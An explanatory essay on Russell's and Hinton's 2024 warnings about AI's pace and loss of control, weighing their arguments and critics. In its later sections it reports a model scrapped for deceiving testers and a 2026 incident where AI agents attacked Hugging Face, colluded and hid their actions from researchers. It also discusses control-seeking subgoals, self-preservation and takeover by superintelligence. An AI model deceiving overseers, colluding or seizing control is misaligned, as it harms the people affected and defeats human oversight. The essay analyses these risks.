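# Stuart Russell's and Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 warnings about the pace of AI, and how expert statements on AI risk are received

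## Who Russell and Hinton are, and what had been said before 2024

Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists who in 2024 repeatedly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing faster than the means to control it. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots. Both had signed a statement on the risk of human extinction in 2023, and both have continued to issue warnings since 2024. In October 2026 Russell commented on a decision by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, as The Information reported in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The following month Hinton spoke of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind, in an interview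 with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

### Hinton and neural networks

Hinton, a Londoner born in 1947, began graduate work on AI at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. Neural networks were then in disrepute, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on the limits of an early version three years before. Hinton's doctoral supervisor also had doubts about them. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reprinted Hinton's recollection that their weekly meetings sometimes ended in a shouting match.

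A neural network is a computer program loosely inspired by the brain. It has many nodes, each holding a number, which influence one another through connections of varying strength. These strengths are called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the network performs well on examples. To train a network to recognise cats, engineers feed it labelled photographs rather than writing down what a cat looks like. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter in whatever direction reduces the error, and repeats this many millions of times. It finds the right direction by tracing the error backwards from the output to calculate how much each connection contributed. Hinton and his colleagues put forward this technique, called backpropagation, in the 1980s. In 2012 he and two students built a network that identified objects in photographs far better than earlier programs, and Google bought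 their company the next year.

The Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hinton shared with John Hopfield of Princeton, was for a different piece of work. Hopfield had built a network that stores images by giving each one a low "energy", a quantity borrowed from the physics of magnetic materials. When given a damaged image, the network changes its nodes step by step to lower the energy until it settles on the closest stored image. Hinton's version, the Boltzmann machine, adds chance. A pattern with energy E appears with probability proportional to e^(−E) (in suitable units), and training lowers the energy of patterns that resemble the examples. The machine therefore learns what is typical of a kind of data and can produce new examples of it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Press release* (2024), described the laureates' methods as the foundation of today's machine learning.

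Hinton had already shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The citation, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), was for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". When he won the Nobel on 8 October 2024, he had been warning about AI in public for well over a year. Both prizes reward success in making neural networks work, which is little evidence of skill at forecasting. The Turing laureates also disagree about the dangers of AI. Bengio shares Hinton's concern, but LeCun does not.

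The systems that alarmed him were large language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained them to American senators by starting with counts of how often pairs of words occur. "Happy birthday", for example, is much more common than "happy under". Text generated from such counts hardly resembles English. A model that uses the three preceding words produces passably grammatical text, but it isn't coherent. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used about 3,000 preceding words, had 175 billion parameters and had learned from several hundred billion words, and its output was coherent over whole essays. Its developers then trained it further on conversations between paid participants, and after that on people's rankings of its answers, to make it behave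 like a polite and reasonably safe assistant.

Nobody writes the rules that such a model follows. Its developers can inspect every parameter and still not understand the principles on which it operates, as Russell told the senators. Much of the argument about control starts from this fact.

### Russell and the problem of control

Russell comes from the other main tradition in AI, which builds systems from logic, probability and planning. He studied physics at Oxford and computer science at Stanford and joined Berkeley in 1986, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*. His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is used at 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*. The Bennett School's *Stuart Russell* lists him as director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and as the BBC's Reith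 Lecturer in 2021.

Russell wrote *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) for general readers. The book criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. This works well for chess but badly when the objective leaves out something people care about. Russell calls this failure the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. The consequences are worse with a more capable machine, because it can also take steps to prevent people from interfering. He proposes building a machine that stays uncertain about what people want, and so has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off.

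Russell's favourite real-world example is weaker than his argument. In his Senate testimony, he said that social media algorithms, trained to maximise clicks, had learned to manipulate their users and polarise societies. He based this claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and added that the companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments impossible.

By mid-2023 Russell had been concerned with AI risk for about a decade. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he has said that he first used the word "alignment" in 2014 for matching a machine's goals to human ones, and that he now regrets the term because perfect alignment is unattainable. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, later gave him an award partly for "his leadership in creating the field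 of AI safety", as AIhub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported. Unlike Hinton's two prizes, this award recognises work on the risks Russell warns about.

Both men repeatedly use four terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Russell defines it more strictly, as machines at least as capable as humans "in every relevant dimension". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

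The last two overlap but are not the same. A program that copies itself across the internet might escape all control yet do only limited damage. A group that used an obedient AI to design a pandemic could threaten humanity without losing control of the AI. Russell and Hinton also worry about misuse, but they are most associated with the danger in the overlap, that people could lose control of a system capable enough to make the loss permanent.

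### The warnings of 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4, then the leading AI model, the following March. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It proposed using the pause to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. It cited a dozen works, including Russell's *Human Compatible*, for its claim of profound risk. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Russell, Bengio and Elon Musk. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

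Hinton did not sign. Smithsonian Magazine reported that he told CNN the United States should not stop while other countries, such as China, carried on. But he was already uneasy. When CBS News asked him that same month whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable".

In early May, Hinton announced that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. He wrote on Twitter that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on the company, according to Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023). Some journalists interpreted this as an attack on Google. Hinton denied it and said that Google had acted "very responsibly". He also gave his age, 75, as a reason for leaving.

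Hinton had recently changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview that Hamilton (2023) summarised for the Associated Press in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. For most of his career he had assumed that artificial networks were an inferior imitation of the brain. Two comparisons made him doubt this. First, a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton put the best language models at a trillion or fewer, yet GPT-4 seemed to him to know hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better way of learning than the brain. Second, identical copies of a model can run on many machines, and whatever one copy learns it can pass to all the others, whereas a physicist has to teach what she knows slowly. He had expected machines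 to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but now tentatively said 5 to 20.

Hinton then used subgoals, the goals a system adopts because they help it achieve the goal it was given, to explain why AI might seek control. At a conference covered by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over one's surroundings, so a capable system would soon find control useful. Russell had been making a similar argument for years.

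Russell was more cautious than Hinton about what the models of 2023 could do. Having more factual knowledge than any person does not make a model more intelligent. Russell also told the senators about his own group's research, in which Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style. He concluded that apparently superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory, because it fails in situations unlike those in the training data.

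Russell and Hinton both signed a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people who worked in AI had signed it. They included Bengio, Norvig and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the text was kept short to let them see how many others shared that concern. Because it was so short,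 the statement did not include a date, a probability or a policy.

Russell testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. The other witnesses were Bengio (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023) and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his spoken statement, Russell asked for a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves (Russell, *AI Regulation*, 2023). Under his proposal, systems that broke the rules would have to leave the market. He wanted the law to go beyond the voluntary safety commitments that the large AI companies had made four days earlier.

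The principle behind the list came from aviation and medicine, where the maker has to show that a product is safe before selling it. Russell conceded in the longer testimony that this was very hard to apply to AI, because nobody knew how to write down a criterion that would rule out exactly the systems that pose an existential risk. His rules were therefore a minimum, and a system could satisfy all of them and still be dangerous.

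On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They took on no binding obligations but agreed to meet again, and further summits followed.

### Pace, danger and response

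A warning about AI can combine claims about how fast AI is advancing, how dangerous it is, and what people should do about it. People often accept or reject these claims together, although each needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can measure progress, at least in part, by testing successive models on the same tasks. The danger of superintelligence is harder to measure because no such system existed when the warnings were made, so arguments about it depend on reasoning about goals and incentives and on any evidence from current models. A proposal such as a pause raises further questions about what people would give up and whether rivals would comply.

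In 2023 Russell and Hinton agreed that AI was dangerous but differed on timing and, even more, on how to respond. Hinton gave a forecast of 5 to 20 years, while Russell declined to give one. Russell thought that more data and computing power would probably not produce AGI by themselves and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed, including a way for AI systems to plan over long periods. He considered it very difficult to predict when those would come. Russell signed the call for a pause and proposed a list of rules to the Senate. Hinton said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries competed, and admitted, "I don't have a solution at present." LeCun differed from both on the danger. He too expected intelligent machines, but completely disagreed that they would dominate people simply because they were smarter.

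Russell used a story from physics to argue for acting before experts agree on a forecast. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. One story proves little about forecasts, and AI experts have also erred in the other direction. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. But Russell's argument requires only that nobody can say when the missing pieces will arrive. Preparing too early would waste some effort, while preparing too late could leave people with a system they cannot stop.

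## What Hinton said in 2024, and his reasons

Unlike Russell, Hinton was willing to say when he expected machines to overtake people. He gave dates at Oxford in February 2024 and again in Stockholm that December, when he collected his Nobel Prize. Both times he also explained why he expected this and why it worried him. Readers can test most of his reasons now, without waiting to see whether the dates were right.

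### From Oxford to Stockholm

On 19 February Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture, Oxford's annual public lecture, under the title "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" He promised a genuine public lecture on the basics of AI, why he thinks it understands, and its dangers, according to *“Godfather of AI” gives lecture on AI and its risks* in the student newspaper Cherwell. Lofthouse (2024), in *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, listed the dangers: fake voices and videos, job losses that might feed angry populism, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, cybercrime and deliberate pandemics. Hinton ranked a possible takeover by superintelligent systems above all of these. Such systems could take over by manipulating people to gain power, and competition between them would make matters worse.

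Hinton once believed that superintelligence could be up to a century away, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024). According to a blogger's notes on his slides for the lecture, *AI之父辛顿最新演讲* (2024), he gave a 50% chance that digital intelligence would surpass biological intelligence within 20 years.

In June, for an oral history at the University of Edinburgh, Hinton explained why he focused on AI's existential threat when other threats were more immediate. He said people already recognised the other threats, but many dismissed this one as science fiction and thought chatbots were parrots that understood nothing.

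The Nobel committee reached Hinton on 8 October 2024. In the Nobel Prize interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he was asked what would allay his fears. He said he had no simple recipe, and that people needed to find out in the next few years whether there was a way to deal with the threat. He thought governments could force the big companies to spend much more on safety research.

Hinton gave a longer interview on 6 December, while in Stockholm for the ceremony. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he separated people's misuse of AI, which he called urgent, from the longer-term problem of AI taking over. He worried less than others about biased algorithms, because an engineer can freeze a model's weights (its parameters) and measure its bias, whereas people change their behaviour when they know they are being measured. He thought it "crazy" that companies were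 publishing the weights of large models for anyone to adapt.

Hinton's banquet speech on 10 December was much shorter. BetaKit printed it in full in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"*. He began with AI's benefits, which he said would be wonderful if people shared them equally, then warned about echo chambers, surveillance, phishing, viruses and weapons that choose whom to kill. He ended with digital beings more intelligent than people, saying, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." He also said there was now evidence that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first, but he did not say what the evidence was. Later that month he told the BBC that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

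### The forecast of dates

Hinton gave his most precise forecast on 6 December, when he guessed that there was a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. He then remembered that he had given the same answer a year before, and changed it to 4 to 19 years.

The two versions cover the same calendar years, roughly 2028 to 2043. Hinton had subtracted the year that had passed, so the models released in 2024 had not changed his estimate. He added that it might take much longer and could just possibly happen a bit sooner. He also called it "quite likely" within 20 years, which sounds like rather more than an even chance.

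This forecast is hard to prove wrong. If nobody has built a system smarter than us by 2043, Hinton can fairly say that he gave it only even odds. He also did not define "smarter than us". He said GPT-4 already knew thousands of times more than any one person, yet he did not count it as smarter than people, so he must have meant something other than knowledge.

He was more definite that people know little about what happens afterwards. In the same interview he said that anybody who thinks it will all be fine is "crazy", and that anybody who thinks AI will inevitably take over is crazy too. He had sounded gloomier in June, when he told the University of Edinburgh that it was "improbable, but maybe possible" that people could develop superintelligent beings and keep them under control. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years that he had suggested in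 February as a reasonable figure for governments, unless he thinks humanity would survive most losses of control.

The interviewer in Stockholm also asked Hinton what he would have done differently. Hinton said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner. He had assumed that superintelligence was a long way off and that the job for the time being was to make machines more intelligent. Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter, but Hinton said most people don't think about that problem until it gets close.

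### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton's first reason for expecting smarter machines is that identical copies of a model can share what they learn, an advantage that had helped to change his mind in 2023. Engineers can run thousands of copies and give each one different data. Each copy computes how its weights should change based on its own data, and every copy then adjusts its weights by the average of these changes. The copies remain identical, and each has learned something from all the data. Hinton set out this argument for an October 2023 talk in Toronto that had the same title as the Oxford lecture. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?* reprints his abstract.

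Brains cannot pool knowledge in this way because no two have the same neurons with the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to anybody else. Whatever a person has not taught to others dies with her, which is why Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". Its advantage is that it uses very little power. In an abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, which he gave in June 2025, he estimated that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do.

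Developers routinely use versions of this mechanism to train large models, but the inference from knowing more to being more intelligent is doubtful. Pooling lets a model take in far more material than a person could, but that doesn't mean it learns more from each page. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 7 billion words in 80 years. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the Senate had learned from several hundred billion words, dozens of times as many, so by this measure people learn more efficiently. The sharing also happened mostly during training. Once a company released a chatbot in 2024, its weights normally stayed fixed, so whatever one copy picked up in a conversation did not reach the others.

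Hinton has since argued that models can improve without much more data. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Hinton told a conference in New York that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. He said the contradiction signals that something needs correcting, and the model can train on it without new data. He compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated experts and then surpassed them by generating its own games. The comparison works well for mathematics, where a program can check a proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go. In other subjects, a contradiction shows that at least one belief is false but not which one, and the model may still need evidence from the world to find out.

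### Whether language models understand

Hinton hoped the Nobel would make him more credible, above all when he says that language models "really do understand what they're saying". He illustrates the claim with a tiny network he built in 1985, which learned about family trees by predicting a relative from a person and a relationship. Programmers of the time would have written rules for this, such as that the husband of a person's mother is that person's father. Hinton's network instead turned each word into a set of numerical features and learned how the features of some words predict those of the next. It stored no sentences, but it could complete ones it had never seen. He regards today's language models as descendants of this network, and as the best available model of how people understand language.

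Chatbots' mistakes don't change Hinton's view of them. When a chatbot invents a fact, he prefers to say that it confabulates, the word psychologists use when people fill gaps in their memory without noticing. His example is John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified in the Watergate hearings. Dean got many details of meetings wrong, but recordings later confirmed the gist of his testimony.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his school reject all this. They hold that people are born with a capacity for language that machines lack, and that language models process words in a completely different way from people. Hinton replied in October that neural networks handle language much better than anything Chomsky's school has produced. That is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a machine can do a task very well without doing it the way people do.

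He gave a better reply in the interview with the University of Edinburgh. When he was a student there in the 1970s, his colleagues admired a program by Terry Winograd that obeyed typed commands to move simulated blocks. They said the program understood if it could put the right block in the blue box. Neural networks can now do far more, but people who doubt them no longer accept this kind of evidence and call the same ability statistics. Hinton can fairly ask these critics what evidence they would accept.

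Lichtenberg also quotes a different objection, which the psychologist Gary Marcus made in 2026. Marcus wrote that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings, and that talking like those beings is no evidence that the models experience anything. Lichtenberg concludes that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. It doesn't, because Hinton's warning requires only that a system represent the world accurately enough to make plans that work. A system may not need an inner life for that, just as a chess program doesn't need one to win. Hinton has made his case harder to defend than necessary by tying it to whether machines are beings that understand as people do.

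### Subgoals and the pursuit of control

Hinton had argued in 2023 that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon pursue control. In June 2024 he added that engineers would cause this problem themselves. He said that anyone who builds a robot to go out into the world has to give it some sense of self-preservation, or it will damage itself. He called this "the beginning of a slippery path" to the robot having desires of its own. The builder, he said, also has to let it create subgoals, because a robot that needs instructions for every step isn't much use.

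According to Hinton, LeCun's answer is that people will build these systems and so can make them do what people want. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, takes a similar line. The Chinese journalist 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, reported Huang's view that AI is software with an objective and no will, so engineers can make it safe by isolating it. But Hinton's argument starts from software with an objective. Such software doesn't need a will to seek money, computers and access, only enough planning ability to work out that they would help it meet its objective.

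A more serious difficulty is that control is worth pursuing only when the benefit outweighs the effort and risk. A system that has to translate a letter by noon gains nothing by taking over a data centre, and trying would probably make it miss the deadline. The argument is therefore much stronger for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, than for small tasks with a clear end. It also assumes that the system expects to succeed, since a failed attempt might lead its owners to switch it off. Hinton's claim that control helps with nearly everything is plausible, but it doesn't imply that every capable system will seek control.

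Hinton has refined the argument himself. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, relates his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a smarter one, Hinton said, would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. Greater intelligence therefore prevents crude misreadings of instructions, but a system can know what people want and still not make that its main concern. Hinton also pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI, told to exploit a software flaw, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents worked together and hid their actions from the researchers. This supports the claim that systems adopt deception as a means to an end, but it is weaker evidence that they seek control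 in general, since their task already involved breaking into something.

He made a further argument at Oxford, which holds even if most systems lack that subgoal. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, described it as survival of the fittest. If superintelligent systems compete, the ones that grab the most resources will become the smartest and prevail over the rest. The argument's weak point is that, for now, companies and their customers decide which systems survive, and they have good reason to discard one that takes resources from its owner, if they notice. Hinton later replied, as Lichtenberg reports, that companies in a race select for the smartest AI, and that this is unlikely to produce beings that are nice to people.

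### The baby and the mother

Finally, Hinton argues that people would probably lose control to a system that wanted it, because less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He told the Nobel interviewer he knew of only one good example, a baby controlling its mother. The two do not differ much in intelligence, and evolution "had to put a lot of work into" making the arrangement hold.

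This is thin evidence. His comparison is mainly with other animals, which did not design the human brain, did not choose what people would learn and cannot read human neurons. Developers can do all of these things with a neural network, though so far they understand little of what they read. He also leaves out human institutions, in which boards of directors supervise engineers who are cleverer than they are and voters dismiss governments full of experts. These gaps in intelligence are small, as Hinton would point out, and nobody knows whether audits and elections would still work if the gap were very large. That uncertainty is a reason for concern, but it doesn't justify a confident prediction either way.

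Hinton himself described some ways people can control AI. He compared training an AI to bringing up a child. Developers can reward good behaviour and punish bad, he said, but above all they can choose the examples it learns from. He complained that chatbots learn from everything their makers can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read. By August 2025 he had turned the example of the baby, which he had first used as a reason for pessimism, into a proposal that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people. Evolution took millions of years to produce those instincts, and Hinton has not explained how engineers would reproduce them.

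### What he wanted done

In a 2024 interview before the Oxford lecture, Hinton suggested that 30 percent of AI researchers should work on safety, compared with about 1 percent at the time, according to a Financial Times column that Today in the Markets republished. "I'm not preaching a particular solution, I'm just preaching the problem," he said. The University of Toronto's *In his words* quotes him at a press conference in October, on the day of the prize, saying that many of the best young researchers should work on safety. He also said that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities those researchers need. He singled out OpenAI that day as a company that should not be able to put safety research "on the back burner".

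The proposal follows from Hinton's uncertainty about whether people can control superintelligent AI, which he thinks research should try to resolve. But the research might fail or succeed too late, and Hinton did not say what should happen then. He also did not say what counts as safety research, so a company could relabel work it would have done anyway to make its chatbot more reliable.

Hinton asked for measures he thought governments might actually take, and so did not ask for a halt. Cherwell reported that he wanted countries and companies to pause development until they had agreed on safety measures. This fits badly with what he had said in 2023, when he called stopping naive, and with his last warning at Oxford, which Lofthouse reports as "no one will turn it off". By September 2026 he was asking for somewhat more. He wanted independent evaluators to test models on the government's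 behalf, and he told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

### Hinton's record as a forecaster

Critics of Hinton's forecasts often cite his 2016 prediction about radiologists. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training them because neural networks would read scans better than they did within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Huang says demand for them has grown because AI lets them handle more cases, which brings hospitals more income.

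Hinton has since accepted that he was wrong, and gives two reasons. Demand for health care is elastic, so when scans become cheaper to read, doctors order more of them and the work doesn't run out. He also had not fully understood what radiologists do besides reading scans. Huang's explanation is much the same. He distinguishes a job's purpose from its tasks, and says that AI has taken over tasks.

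Hinton's mistake about radiology matters more for some of his warnings than for others. He predicted both what software would be able to do and what hospitals would do as a result, and the second prediction failed more clearly. His forecasts of mass unemployment also combine a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about how employers will respond, so they deserve the same suspicion. His forecast that AI will become smarter than people is only about capability. For that forecast, the radiology mistake is mainly a reason to doubt his confidence in short deadlines.

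The rest of his record is mixed. He was right about neural networks for decades while most of his field said they would never work, but his timing was poor. As a student he kept promising his supervisor that he would give up if he could not make them work in another six months. In the 1980s he and Terrence Sejnowski were "completely convinced" that Boltzmann machines must be how the brain works, as he told his Nobel audience, and they were wrong. In both cases he was too sure, first of the date and then of the idea. He advises young researchers to hold on to an unpopular idea until they find out why it is wrong, though he adds that most such ideas are wrong and that he is very good at ignoring what other people say. That temperament suits a scientist who needs one big success better than it suits a forecaster, who needs to be right on average.

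Huang criticized Hinton much more strongly in September 2026. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," he told Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). He called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and said that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe was not science just because a scientist had said it, according to NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임* (2026). Huang sells the chips that most AI runs on, so he has a lot to lose if governments slow its development. He is also wrong about all of Hinton's predictions, since Hinton was right that neural networks would work, and they are the reason anyone buys those chips for AI. His objection to the percentage is stronger, because Hinton has never derived it from data and has called such numbers "just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating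 alien beings?*

Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October. He said he was only pointing to a serious risk and was not predicting anything specific, but he has given a 50% chance within a stated range of years, which is a specific prediction. If someone told you that there was a 10 percent chance of a bus crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". This is a fair answer to the complaint about his record, since someone can be wrong about radiologists and still be right that a small chance of disaster is worth avoiding. But it assumes the 10 percent figure, which Huang disputes. For a bus, that figure could come from accident records. Staying off a bus also means giving up little, while Hinton expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine. Taken literally, the comparison implies stopping AI development, but Hinton wants to steer it.

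Hinton and Huang disagree less about what AI laboratories should do than their quarrel suggests. Huang told Klein that a laboratory that thinks it has lost control of its models should not release them until it regains control. He said that Nvidia devotes 80 percent of its research and development to checking that its designs work. He estimated that AI laboratories devote roughly 80 percent to new capabilities and 20 percent to safety and evaluation, and said that they should gradually reverse those proportions. Safety would then get a larger share than Hinton asked for in 2024, although Hinton's figure was a share of researchers rather than resources.

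## What Russell said in 2024, and his reasons

Russell thought in 2024 that making AI systems safe was the wrong task, whereas Hinton wanted companies to spend far more on it. In a July talk to AI safety researchers, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell called the idea of "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it assumes that one group hands over a finished system and another group then works out how to make it safe. He compared this to making the contents of an alien spaceship safe for humanity. He wanted developers to build systems that are safe by construction, with mathematical guarantees. He said the field should become much more like aviation and much less like "avant-garde cookery theater".

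Russell explained more of his thinking later that month in Paris, in a public interview that Bello (2024) published as *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*. Imane Bello works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

### A possible detour

Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, believed that developers already had the basic template for AGI, much as the Wright brothers had for the aeroplane. Russell thought many basic concepts were still missing. He agreed with LeCun on one point: large language models might be a detour on the route to AGI, and enlarging them was not the answer.

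In Paris he guessed that the approach would plateau, for two reasons. Developers were running out of good text, and training on more of it was getting more expensive. A larger dataset needs a larger network, and the computing required grows with the size of both, so twice the data takes about four times the computing.

His second reason was that a system shouldn't need so much data in the first place. A trained network is a circuit, a fixed arrangement of connections through which numbers pass. Russell thought circuits were a poor way to represent some ordinary concepts. In Go, for example, stones form a group if they connect vertically or horizontally. One English sentence or two lines of Python can define this, and the definition works on a board of any size. A circuit that can tell whether any two stones belong to the same group is enormous, and a bigger board needs a different circuit.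 He suspected that networks learn something like the printed tables of cosines that people used before calculators, with many stored values and some interpolation between them.

Russell overstated how much data the models needed when he said in Paris that they had already seen a million times more text than any human being has ever read. A person could read about 7 billion words in a lifetime, and a million times that is 7 quadrillion, far more than any developer had collected. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gave the figure as thousands of times, which is enough to support his point.

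He also disagreed with Hinton about whether the models understand. A colleague had asked ChatGPT which is bigger, an elephant or a cat, and it correctly answered the elephant. When asked which is *not* bigger, it replied that neither was bigger than the other. Russell concluded that ChatGPT had no internal picture of big elephants and little cats, so it couldn't have used one to get the first answer right. That conclusion is too strong, because a system could represent the sizes correctly and still misinterpret the word "not", as people sometimes do. The example does show that a right answer is poor evidence of how a system reached it.

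Russell still didn't think that AGI was safely far away. Executives had told him that the next generation of systems would be able to plan, and that systems in the laboratory were already carrying out plans with hundreds of steps. He didn't know what the companies were adding to their language models, because they kept it secret. When a member of the Paris audience pressed him, he replied that people could either be absolutely confident that the spending would produce nothing or ask how the companies proposed to control what they built if they succeeded.

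Russell has since changed his mind about the limits. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, describes a July 2026 podcast interview in which Russell said that large reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits". These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which weakens his objection to circuits, because a model that can take as many steps as it needs can apply the rule for Go groups one stone at a time.

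### The pull of 15 quadrillion dollars

Russell did not rely on a forecast, so much of his warning in 2024 concerned the money at stake. He said in July that AGI would be worth at least about 15 quadrillion dollars, which makes a trillion dollars for data centres small by comparison. He described this value as a "magnetic force" from the future that grows stronger with every step closer to AGI, making it harder to stop or change direction.

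He had published the calculation behind a similar figure in *If We Succeed*. If AGI allowed everyone on Earth to live as well as somebody at the 88th percentile in the United States, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of $674 trillion. Russell discounted future income at 5 percent a year. The present value of a yearly sum that continues forever is that sum divided by the discount rate, and $674 trillion divided by 0.05 is about $13.5 quadrillion. The value would fall to $9.4 quadrillion if the gain arrived gradually over 10 years, or to $6.8 quadrillion if it took 20.

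Discounting also explains why the pull gets stronger. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a payoff 20 years away is worth 38 percent of its full value today, and one 5 years away is worth 78 percent. An investor who comes to expect AGI in 5 years instead of 20 therefore has reason to spend about twice as much, even if nothing else has changed.

Russell was wrong to call his figure a minimum, because it assumes that the benefits reach everybody, and he had warned in 2022 that companies or countries might hoard them. Most of the gain would also go to AGI's users rather than its builders. But the argument still holds after very large deductions. An investor who expected a 1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent share of the gain would still value the prize at $1.35 trillion.

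Whether investors keep believing in AI matters more. In Paris, Russell cited estimates that spending on AI would total $500 billion by the end of 2024, while revenues were below $10 billion. A year later in Shanghai, he warned that the bubble could burst if returns did not come quickly (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*). It had not burst by February 2026, when analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in that year alone (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

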